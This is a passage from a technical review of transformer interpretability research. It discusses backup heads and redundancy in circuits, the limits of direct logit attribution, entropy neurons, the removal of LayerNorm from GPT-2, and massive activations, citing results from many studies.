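In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested each head for interactions by replacing its activation in a normal run with one from a sentence with unrelated names, and by restoring its normal activation in a run on that sentence. If a head's effect didn't depend on the rest of the model, both tests would give the same result. But restoring one name mover, head 9 of layer 9, raised the logit difference by 2.58, while replacing it lowered the difference by only 0.29. The interaction is the gap between these two effects, −2.28.

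They also found that ablating the name movers changes the effects of some known backups far more than those of others. Of the four that behave like name movers, three had about the same effect before and after. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and one went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. A ranking by growth would tend to miss heads whose effects don't grow, which may help explain why Gong and colleagues' top eight included only half of the known backups. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups used different replacement values.

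The effect of the 118 heads outside the published circuit also depends on whether the circuit is intact. Ablating those heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated, so no single number can describe their relevance.

Researchers use compiled transformers to check circuit-finding methods, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interactions in 99 of 129 of them. Success on these transformers is therefore weak evidence that a method can find backups.

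*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses replacement and restoration to sort a circuit's connections into logic gates. At an AND gate, every incoming signal is necessary, so replacing one removes the effect, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. At an OR gate, any one signal is enough, so replacing one changes little, but restoring one brings the effect back. Signals at an ADDER gate contribute separately, and both tests detect them.

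In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, the OR gates mostly joined components with the same function. A faithful circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate, but a complete circuit needs all of them. When Chen and colleagues combined the two tests, the resulting circuits varied less from one search to the next and removing them did more damage, but they were not noticeably more faithful.

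This approach works well for redundant signals that are active at the same time, but it can miss a dormant backup. In the original four-component network, B is 0 for both answers while A is present. Restoring B's normal value in a run with the opposite answer therefore changes nothing, so the test can't distinguish B from D.

### Correcting gradients for redundancy

Redundancy can be hard to detect even within a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with value 1 and ignores a third with value 0. If one of the first two tokens loses its attention, the softmax moves that attention to the other, and the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only when both lose it.

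The gradients show the same problem. If sⱼ is the attention on token j and gⱼ is how strongly that attention affects the output, the gradient with respect to token j's attention score is

sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

The gradient is close to zero when all the tokens with substantial attention carry the same information. Edin and colleagues flatten the attention weights while calculating gradients, which gives more weight to tokens with different information. For example, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become roughly 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The product of the first and third weights, which determines the gradient here, rises from about 0.01 to 0.04. With two further corrections, the method had the highest average score on one measure in a benchmark of circuit-finding methods, and about matched an earlier gradient method on another.

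Gradients can also vanish when a component's direct effect on the output cancels its effect through later layers. *AtP* prevents this cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the error in gradient estimates to the response of later components and uses second derivatives to correct it, but leaves the completeness of circuits to future work.

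These corrections help reveal components that are active but seem unimportant because something offsets their loss. They don't test what happens when a whole group is removed. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found that, in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, ablating a group of early components together did 14 times as much damage as the individual ablations predicted.

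### Does a backup belong in the explanation?

An explanation of why the intact model answered "Mary" can reasonably leave out a dormant backup, just as an account of how Suzy's rock broke the bottle doesn't need to mention that Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Including every component that might have acted would also make explanations very long, since each possible removal could activate different backups. Edin and colleagues similarly argue that whether to measure components jointly or separately depends on the causal question.

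This argument is weaker for the backup name movers, because as a group they contribute directly to the logit difference even in the intact model (0.57, compared with 2.52 for the name movers). Removing them also does about as much damage as removing the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues would also dispute the word "dormant", since most of the backups they tested responded to the name movers' signal in proportion to its strength.

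Mueller opposes leaving out redundant causes in general, even if only a few would be lost. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so a method that misses redundant components could consistently overlook the same kinds of information. Adding more examples of the same kind wouldn't correct this bias.

The case for including backups is strongest when an explanation must predict how changing the model will affect its behavior. "A supplies the answer" correctly describes the four-component network, but it would be wrong to conclude that deleting A will remove the behavior. Gong and colleagues warn that an analyst could similarly believe a behavior is gone when the model now produces it another way. This matters for pruning, which deletes parts to make a model smaller, and for unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or abilities.

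*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports that erased knowledge partly returned after later edits. Erasing a fact about the Eiffel Tower from a small Qwen2 model raised the loss on that fact from 0.05 to 8.91. After two further edits to unrelated concepts, the loss fell to 4.85. If these losses are for a single answer, its probability fell from about 95% to 0.01%, then rose to 0.8%. Most of the knowledge was still missing. The experiment shows that checking an edit once is not enough if more edits will follow, but it doesn't show that a backup caused the partial recovery.

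Evidence on editing also suggests that finding the active components may not be enough. *LACUNA* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, the success of editing and unlearning did not causally depend on targeting the parameters that localization methods picked out. Mueller suggests that this may be partly because redundant causes were missed. This remains a conjecture, because researchers rarely know where a model stores a piece of knowledge.

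Having to supply the primary set is less of a problem for someone who plans to delete particular components, because those components are the primary set. They could also delete the components and test the model, but the tests would cover only the prompts they tried, and a poor result wouldn't show which components to remove next. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) finds that circuits located before further training can become outdated as the weights change, though circuits for factual knowledge, which consist largely of MLPs, are more stable. A list of backups may therefore predict the effect of deleting components better than the effect of further training.

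## Can a component matter without writing anything toward the answer?

Ablating every component of a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers often start with *direct logit attribution*, which needs only one run of the model. It takes what a component wrote to the residual stream at the last token and converts it to logits, as if nothing else were in the stream. If these logits barely favor one candidate answer over the others, the component seems safe to leave out.

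If c is the component's output, σ the normalization divisor recorded in the intact run, G the learned rescaling and W the unembedding,

attribution(c) = (1/σ) · c · G · W

This gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. For indirect object identification, a researcher would subtract the number for the wrong name from the number for the correct one.

This measure misses components that work mainly through others, such as the S-inhibition heads that steer the name movers. It also treats σ as a constant, although the component helped to determine σ, and this can hide a component that matters. Finally, it counts every write in full, even if a later component erases it by writing the opposite, so it can credit a component with an effect that never reaches the output.

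### An early head whose output later heads erase

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes erasure in gelu-4l, a small four-layer language model. The researchers ran the model on 300 passages and measured how much of one early head's output remained in the residual stream at each later point. They did this by projecting the stream onto the head's output, so a ratio of 1 means the output is still fully present and 0 means nothing remains in that direction.

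For head 2 of the first layer, the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote, stayed there through the second layer, and fell to about 0 after the third layer's attention heads wrote. Six of those heads wrote in the opposite direction, with a median combined ratio of −0.90. To check that these six were responding to the early head, the researchers subtracted its output only from the information that the third layer's heads copy, and most of the erasure stopped.

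One proposed reason for this clean-up is that the stream has a limited number of dimensions, so clearing information that only the early layers need frees space for later layers. The researchers did not test whether later layers use that space.

The early head's attribution overstates its net influence, as with the erasure that can look like self-repair. If the head's output happens to favor "bottom" over "top", the head gets a large positive attribution and the clean-up heads together get a nearly equal negative one. The clean-up heads then seem to work against "bottom", even though their activity is unrelated to the choice between the two words.

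The researchers looked for prompts where this would happen. They picked four tokens and, for each, wrote a prompt that made the model rank that token first. For example, the model predicts "State" after "I went to university at Michigan", and "bottom" after a sentence about something in a cupboard that ends with "either on the top or on the". The early head had a substantial attribution on all four prompts.

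They then replaced the text that the head reads with 300 unrelated passages of the same length. The head's attributions hardly changed, while those of the highest-scoring heads on each prompt changed a lot. A head that writes the same thing whatever the words are can't supply the information that "State" often follows "Michigan". This head seems to carry information about position instead.

On ordinary text, the attributions of the early head and the clean-up heads had a correlation of only −0.16 across about 30,000 positions, probably because the clean-up heads also have other functions. When the researchers isolated the part of the clean-up heads' output that was computed from what the early head wrote, the correlation was −0.72.

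*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* recommends testing on prompts whose correct answers differ widely, so that accidental contributions average out, and checking attribution against activation patching. Averaging would help less on a task where the answer is always one of the same few words. The study covers one head in one small model, so we can't tell from it how often attribution goes wrong in this way.

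### Neurons that act through the divisor

A few neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small have unusually large output weights but almost no attribution to any particular token. This is strange because training penalizes large weights and should have shrunk any that served no purpose. Earlier researchers had suggested that these neurons regulate the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one token and high when it is spread over many, so it roughly measures the model's uncertainty.

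Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these *entropy neurons* operate. They identified them by their large weights and by a low value of

LogitVar(w) = variance over tokens t of cos(w, uₜ)

where w is the direction a neuron writes and uₜ is the direction that the unembedding reads for token t. A neuron with a low value changes all the logits by about the same amount, which leaves the probabilities nearly as they were.

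Entropy neurons have so little direct effect because they write almost entirely in directions that barely change the unembedding's output. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen such directions in the 768-dimensional stream, even though the unembedding maps to 50,257 tokens and could use all 768 dimensions. The neurons' output still increases the length of the stream's vector, so the final normalization divides everything in the stream by a larger number.

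To see the effect on a prediction, suppose only two tokens are possible. The stream has 3 units in the direction that favors the correct token and 4 units at right angles to it, so its length is 5. Normalization divides the stream by its length, and the unembedding multiplies the favorable part by 5 to give the logit difference. An entropy neuron then adds 12 units at right angles to the rest, in a direction the unembedding maps to zero. This increases the length to √(25 + 144) = 13.

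| State of the network | Divisor | Logit difference | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 13 | 1.15 | 76% |
| Neuron removed, divisor free to change | 5 | 3.00 | 95% |
| Neuron removed, divisor held at 13 | 13 | 1.15 | 76% |

The neuron's attribution is exactly 0, yet removing it raises the probability from 76% to 95%.

Stolfo and colleagues made the same comparison in GPT-2 small. They replaced a neuron's activation with its mean and measured the average absolute change in the model's loss, once letting the divisor change (the total effect) and once holding it at its original value (the direct effect). The two effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

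The quantity 1 − (direct effect / total effect) estimates the share of a neuron's influence that passes through normalization. For the strongest entropy neurons, this share was about 80% in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the gap. Dropout may be one factor, since a version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout had a more distinct set of ignored directions than one trained without it.

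Researchers sometimes hold the divisor fixed to stop normalization from compensating for an ablated head or from amplifying the weak signal in a pruned circuit, but this would also make an entropy neuron look irrelevant. Counting correct predictions would also make it look irrelevant, because dividing every logit by the same number leaves their order unchanged. A logit difference would register the neuron, as it does in the example, even though the neuron does nothing to distinguish one answer from another. Like an opposing component, such a neuron helps explain how far the top token's logit is above the others, but not which token is on top.

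Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that regulate confidence directly. These *token frequency neurons* shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, which moves the predictions toward or away from overall token frequencies. One such neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens. This brings the predictions closer to overall token frequencies because the model otherwise overestimates common tokens. Attribution can detect these neurons, but a researcher who looked only at the difference between the logits of two equally common names would miss them.

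### Hedging on repeated text

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small is one of the strongest entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues kept its activation from rising above its average and compared the loss on each token before and after. The neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions and greatly reduced it on confident wrong ones. One passage misspelled "mesotherapy" as "mesotheraphy". After "Mes", the model predicted the correct spelling, and the neuron's activity reduced the loss from the resulting error.

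The model can be confident on repeated text because it can usually copy the next token from the first occurrence. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens. During the second copy, both the loss and the entropy fell sharply, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially. When the researchers held neuron 2378 down to its average level from the first copy, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain. On natural text with repeated phrases of six tokens, the same intervention lowered entropy by up to 20%.

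The researchers then looked for what activated the neuron. Induction heads detect repetition, so they disabled three of them by forcing each to attend only to the first token, which is roughly what these heads do when nothing repeats. Disabling the strongest head lowered the neuron's activation considerably. Disabling either of the others alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level during the first copy.

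The name "entropy neuron" may describe only part of what these neurons do. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating them switches a model between answering from the prompt and answering from stored knowledge more often than ablating random neurons does. Rescaling the logits hardly changes their order, so if the models always output their top-ranked token, some of this effect must have another cause.

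Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The two versions differ in confidence but have nearly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights. The neurons are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although they could still have different effects if post-training changes how strongly they activate.

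### Removing normalization from GPT-2

Entropy neurons depend on normalization, but the model as a whole may not need it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed it from GPT-2 small by training the model further on 500 million tokens. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did the same for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

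LayerNorm computes a separate divisor σ for every token. Baroni and colleagues replaced it with a constant, σ̄, the average over many tokens:

(x − μ) / σ → (x − μ) / σ̄

The rest of LayerNorm is linear, so it can be merged into the neighboring weights. Replacing every divisor at once damaged the model beyond recovery. They therefore replaced the divisors one at a time, fine-tuning a little after each, and penalized the model when the size of the residual stream varied between tokens. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model for just as long with its LayerNorm intact. The table gives the loss on held-out text from OpenWebText, the dataset used for fine-tuning.

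| GPT-2 model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.025 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 2.5% lower than before, for example 39% instead of 40%. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small but lasting benefit.

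The averages do not show a serious failure on rare inputs. On the Pile, a more varied dataset, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. Three of the 10,000 passages caused this. They contained characters, such as tabs, that never occur in the fine-tuning data, and the loss on some of the tokens that followed was in the millions. The median loss was 1.09, only slightly higher than the original model's 1.01.

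Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling." That is reasonable as a claim about what a model of this kind needs on typical text, but it doesn't show that LayerNorm was irrelevant in the original GPT-2, which stopped working when they removed all of it at once. The fine-tuned model had time to adapt, like the zebra finch that recovers its song after a brain lesion. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the new models as stand-ins for the originals, because their internals are similar but not identical.

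### What happened to attribution and confidence

Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact. Baroni and colleagues subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recomputed the divisor, and compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's attribution. (They call this change the direct effect, whereas Stolfo and colleagues use the term for the change with the divisor held fixed.) In the original GPT-2 small, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect. Without LayerNorm it was necessarily 0%, because there was no divisor to recompute. But attribution in these models can still mislead when later heads erase what an earlier one wrote, because erasure doesn't require normalization.

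Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching, was about as inaccurate without LayerNorm as with it on 480 indirect object prompts. Researchers had expected it to improve without LayerNorm, since normalization was a known source of error in gradients. Most of the error therefore probably comes from other nonlinear steps.

Removing LayerNorm stopped the entropy neurons from working. In GPT-2 medium, the three strongest were the same neurons before and after the removal, and they kept their large weights and low LogitVar. Ablating all three in the original model lowered entropy by over 3% while changing the loss by only 0.1%. Without LayerNorm, the ablation changed neither. This is strong evidence for the mechanism that Stolfo and colleagues proposed. It also means that these neurons are irrelevant in the model without LayerNorm but not in the original.

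The new models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The change was much smaller in GPT-2 XL. Losing the entropy neurons explains only part of this. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three in the fine-tuned control version of GPT-2 small, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

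### The final normalization has a separate role

Later work suggests that the normalization before the output is harder to do without than the normalization inside the layers. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, phased out normalization during training. They multiplied the normalized signal by a gate g and a simple rescaled signal by 1 − g, then lowered g from 1 to 0. This let them remove the normalization inside all the layers together and treat the final one separately.

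With the final normalization in place, lengthening the last stream vector doesn't change the logits, so it can't reduce the loss. Without the normalization, a longer vector means larger logits, and once the correct token is ahead, training can reduce the loss just by scaling everything up. For example, if the correct token leads its only rival by 2 logits, doubling the vector's length doubles the lead to 4 and raises the token's probability from 88% to 98%, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed the final normalization from small models trained on children's stories, the logits grew rapidly. Penalizing the vector for departing from a fixed length largely prevented this.

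Their results also suggest that removing normalization need not cause the extreme losses on the Pile. Their version of GPT-2 XL without any normalization had an average loss of 2.65 there, and one that kept only the final normalization had 2.53.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed normalization to make circuit explanations simple enough for an automated solver to check. Removing all 25 normalization steps from a model of about GPT-2's size through fine-tuning raised its loss by only 0.0087. This model replaces softmax with a similar function that can set attention weights to exactly zero. The 0.0087 increase may understate the effect of removing normalization, because the comparison is with the model before the extra fine-tuning. Measured the same way, the loss of Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 small on OpenWebText fell from 3.101 to 3.080 when LayerNorm was removed.

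None of these studies removed normalization from a model larger than GPT-2 XL. Kanavalau and colleagues note that they have not tested their method on models with the extreme activations common in modern language models. In those models, a fixed divisor would have to suit both extreme and ordinary activations.

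## Are massive activations disposable?

Many language models have a few enormous activations in their residual streams. These are the clearest real example of a constant that a network needs, like C in the four-component network. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted an activation as massive if its magnitude is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

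In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations in the residual stream at each layer. At most four of them are massive. The largest is about 2,000, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. The massive activations always occur in the same two of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, at the first token and at the first period or newline. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token. In Mixtral, they also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

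The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6% of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B the variation was about 1%. By comparison, one ordinary activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so its sign changed from one sequence to the next.

### Setting them to zero or to their means

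Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
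|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

These models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a perplexity of 32,000. The 7B model did worse than that after at most four of its activations were set to zero. Setting the same activations to their means instead barely changed the model's original perplexity.

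As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed an equal number of activations with magnitudes near the median, which did no harm. This control is weaker than it looks, because it changes each activation by only about 0.2, while zeroing the largest massive activation changes it by about 2,500. The mean intervention is a better comparison because it typically moves the largest activation by about 141, hundreds of times the size of an ordinary activation, and the model still works.

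A value can therefore be indispensable even if it carries no information about the input. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare massive activations to the bias in a linear layer, y = Wx + b, where b is the same for every x.

### How a massive activation forms

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, usually MLPs, write the huge values into the residual stream. Later layers add comparatively little to the dimensions that hold them, so the values stay nearly constant through most of the network. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP in layer 2 creates the massive activations and the MLP in layer 31 of 32 removes them.

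The MLPs in these models can create such large values because each neuron multiplies two numbers. The calculation goes as follows:

1. From the normalized input h, neuron i computes two weighted sums, gᵢ and uᵢ.
2. It applies a function called SiLU to gᵢ. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero.
3. It multiplies the result by uᵢ. If SiLU leaves gᵢ unchanged, the product is gᵢ · uᵢ. Doubling h doubles both factors, so it quadruples the product.
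4. The MLP's output in dimension k is a weighted sum of these products, yₖ ≈ Σᵢ wₖᵢ · gᵢ · uᵢ.
5. In the dimensions that become massive, a single direction s dominates this sum, which leaves

yₖ ≈ λₖ · (s · h)²

Here s has length 1, and λₖ is the amplification in dimension k. Normalization gives every h the same length, √d, where d is the number of dimensions. So (s · h)² equals d · cos²θ, where θ is the angle between s and h. With 4,096 dimensions, (s · h)² averages 1 for inputs in random directions and reaches 4,096 for an input that points exactly along s. The same weights can therefore produce an ordinary output for most tokens and a very large one for a few. The massive dimensions share nearly the same s, so they become large together and in fixed ratios.

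The first token usually triggers this amplifier because it can attend only to itself. Every head gives it a weight of 1, so an attention layer applies the same fixed matrix to it in every prompt. This matrix turns the token toward s. In seven models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

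The assumption in step 3 does not hold for most models. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the neurons' gᵢ values before and after SiLU in six models. If SiLU left the values unchanged, their cosine similarity would be 1. It was 0.97 in LLaMA2-7B, the only model that roughly satisfied the assumption, and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

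Mao and colleagues explain the amplification through one dimension of the MLP's input. If the value x in that dimension is large enough, both of a neuron's weighted sums are nearly proportional to x. SiLU then switches off the neurons for which gᵢ is negative and lets the others through, so the output is still approximately x² times a fixed vector. In Llama 3.2 1B, a single neuron accounts for almost all of that vector. At the first token of one sequence, the trigger dimension had a value of 8.8, while every other dimension was below 2 in magnitude.

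They also gave this MLP random inputs. The output had massive activations when they put the largest value in the trigger dimension, but not when they put it in either of two other dimensions. A high value in the trigger dimension seems to be enough to create massive activations, but it may not be necessary. When they set that dimension to 0 at the first token of real sentences, later tokens still attended to that token as strongly as before. Attention to it fell only when they made the value strongly negative.

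*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to one early layer, but attributes them to the normalization weights as well as the MLP. It also reports that making the affected token's representation less rigid improved performance on instruction following and mathematics. The constant a model learns may therefore not be the best one for it.

### Why zeroing does so much damage

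Because of normalization, a massive activation shrinks all the other entries at its token. To estimate by how much, we can use the average values of the two massive activations at LLaMA2-7B's first token, 2,557 and −1,507, and assume that each of the other 4,094 entries has a magnitude of 0.2.

| First token's vector | Divisor | Massive entries after normalization | Size of every other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
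| Unchanged | 46.4 | 55.1 and −32.5 | 0.004 |
| Both massive entries 10% larger | 51.0 | 55.1 and −32.5 | 0.004 |
| Both massive entries zero | 0.2 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

After normalization, the unchanged vector consists almost entirely of its two massive entries. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that normalization makes different tokens with massive activations almost identical, even if their other entries differ. Increasing both massive entries by the same factor hardly changes the normalized vector, which is probably why their natural variation doesn't matter.

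In this example, setting the massive activations to zero removes the constant and makes every other entry more than 200 times larger. Later layers then receive strong signals from a token that had been sending very weak ones. Either change may have caused the collapse in the zeroing experiment, so the collapse does not show that the model needs the huge numbers themselves.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide a way to separate the two in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*. They wanted to store activations with fewer bits, which is difficult when a few are thousands of times larger than the rest. They set the affected tokens to zero before the massive activations could form, then inserted fixed key and value vectors for those tokens in the layers that followed. Keys determine how much attention a token receives, and values determine what a head copies from it. Near the end of the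 network, they also replaced the tokens' residual streams with a fixed vector. They computed all these replacements in advance from 64 passages of text.

At normal precision, this raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity from 5.47 to 5.48 and left its average accuracy at 62.44%. The 70-billion-parameter version's perplexity rose from 3.32 to 3.33. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 66.89% to 65.84%. The models evidently don't need the massive activations if they receive the keys and values those activations would have produced. Other tokens attend heavily to the tokens with massive activations, so a circuit diagram that omitted these keys and values would leave out something that many heads use.

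### Models that tolerate zeroing

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested zeroing on only two language models. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a much wider range of models and included the token that marks the beginning of a text, which the earlier experiment had left out. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of their models.

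| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million |

Setting the massive activations to their means had almost no effect in any of these models, so their variation is disposable in all of them. Whether their constant value is disposable depends on the model.

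Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator that separates the two groups. Model family doesn't predict the result, since zeroing ruined Gemma 3 4B but did almost no harm to Gemma 3 12B. MLP type doesn't predict it either. Phi-4, whose MLP multiplies two numbers in each neuron, tolerated zeroing, while Falcon 7B, which has the simpler kind, did not.

The researchers noticed a weak tendency for zeroing to do more harm in models whose massive activations appear suddenly, stay constant through the middle layers and then disappear suddenly. Falcon 2 11B, which tolerated zeroing, builds them up in several steps. Gemma 7B is an exception. Its massive activations rise sharply in the last layer instead of falling, yet zeroing them destroyed its predictions.

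The pattern may arise because the experiment zeroes the activations at only one layer. If several layers contribute to a massive activation, the later ones may restore enough of it for the model to keep working. LLaMA2-7B creates its massive activations almost entirely in one layer, so later layers would not restore them. Zeroing the same dimensions after every layer would test this explanation. Until someone runs that test, finding that zeroing at one layer does no harm is weak evidence that a model can do without the activations altogether.

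The effect of zeroing massive activations also depends on the text used for testing. In Gemma 3 1B, zeroing them raised perplexity from 9.79 to only 10.21 on Wikipedia text, but from 16.56 to 21.01 on a collection of books.

### When perplexity hides the damage

A model can completely lose some abilities even when its perplexity rises only moderately. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, studied models that replace each MLP with many alternatives, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They found that a handful of experts create the massive activations. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these are three of the 6,144 experts, one in each of three consecutive early layers. Removing all three eliminated the massive activations.

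In the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Su and colleagues removed ten such experts out of 15,677. The model's score fell from 97.6% to 4.0% on a set of mathematics problems and from 63.4% to zero on a set of programming problems. Removing random experts instead left the scores at 98.0% and 62.4%. Removing the ten experts also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 3.33 to 5.18, which alone might have looked tolerable.

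These results don't isolate the massive activations, because removing an expert also removes everything else it computes. Replacing the experts' outputs at the affected tokens with constants would show how much of the loss comes from the missing constant. Perplexity also rises much less for the more tolerant models in Owen and colleagues' table than for DeepSeek-R1. But a small change in perplexity doesn't show that nothing important was lost, especially in a model that has to reason through many steps.

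### Other architectures

Massive activations also occur in some vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that zeroing the two largest in one such model, CLIP ViT-L, significantly reduced its accuracy at recognizing objects, while setting them to their mean values hardly changed it.

They also tested models with *registers*, extra learned tokens that earlier researchers thought collected information about the whole image. They replaced every register's activation at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four models of different sizes, so this task did not require any information the registers held about individual images.

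Massive activations are not always constant. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines transformers that generate images by removing noise step by step. In these models, massive activations occur in all layers, and their size depends mainly on how far the process has advanced and almost not at all on the text prompt. Replacing them with their average over all the steps would erase that information, so mean ablation could harm these models even though it is harmless in language models.

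*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports massive activations in two kinds of network without attention, which suggests that they can have some use besides attracting attention. The paper proposes that they make a network's output more stable. A simple neuron switches on or off when the weighted sum of its inputs crosses zero. If one input is very large, that sum is usually far from zero, so a small disturbance to the other inputs won't flip the neuron.

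To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the largest activations in three small transformers. In a model trained on Shakespeare, this reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing the same number of random activations left it at 63.7%. Zeroing the largest activations also reduced the share of predictions that survived small input changes designed to cause errors, from 59.4% to 2.0%. However, zeroing disrupts the network in other ways too, as the normalization example shows, so setting the activations to their means would be a useful comparison. In the Shakespeare model and Pythia 160M, the large values occur at every token, so they may be a different phenomenon from the few isolated values in LLaMA2-7B.

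### Are they an accident of the architecture?

Some researchers regard massive activations as a side effect of how transformers are built, while others think the models need them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested one version of the first view. The residual stream is both the working space for every layer and the source of the final answer. If massive activations exist only because these two roles conflict, giving the answer its own stream should remove them.

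Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters that had two streams. Layers could write to and erase from the first stream, but could only add to the second. By the end of training, only the second stream determined the output. An unusually large dimension still appeared in it. In the 290-million-parameter model, this dimension was 7 times the median dimension, compared with 28 times in a standard model, but it was more concentrated on the first token. Penalizing the model for writing to the second stream concentrated it further. Vemula concludes that massive activations are probably functional.

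A simpler explanation may be that the model carried the large value over from the first stream to the second without depending on it there. The second stream receives its contents from the first through a learned map that starts as an exact copy, and the same dimension was large in both. A ratio of 7 is also far below the usual threshold of about 1,000 for a massive activation.

A standard model with extra normalization of its queries and keys had a ratio of only 6.8, no concentration on the first token, and about the same perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with much smaller peak activations without worsening perplexity. Models can evidently do well when trained without massive activations, but deleting these activations from a model that has learned to use them may still harm it.

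## Are attention sinks only a place for unused attention?

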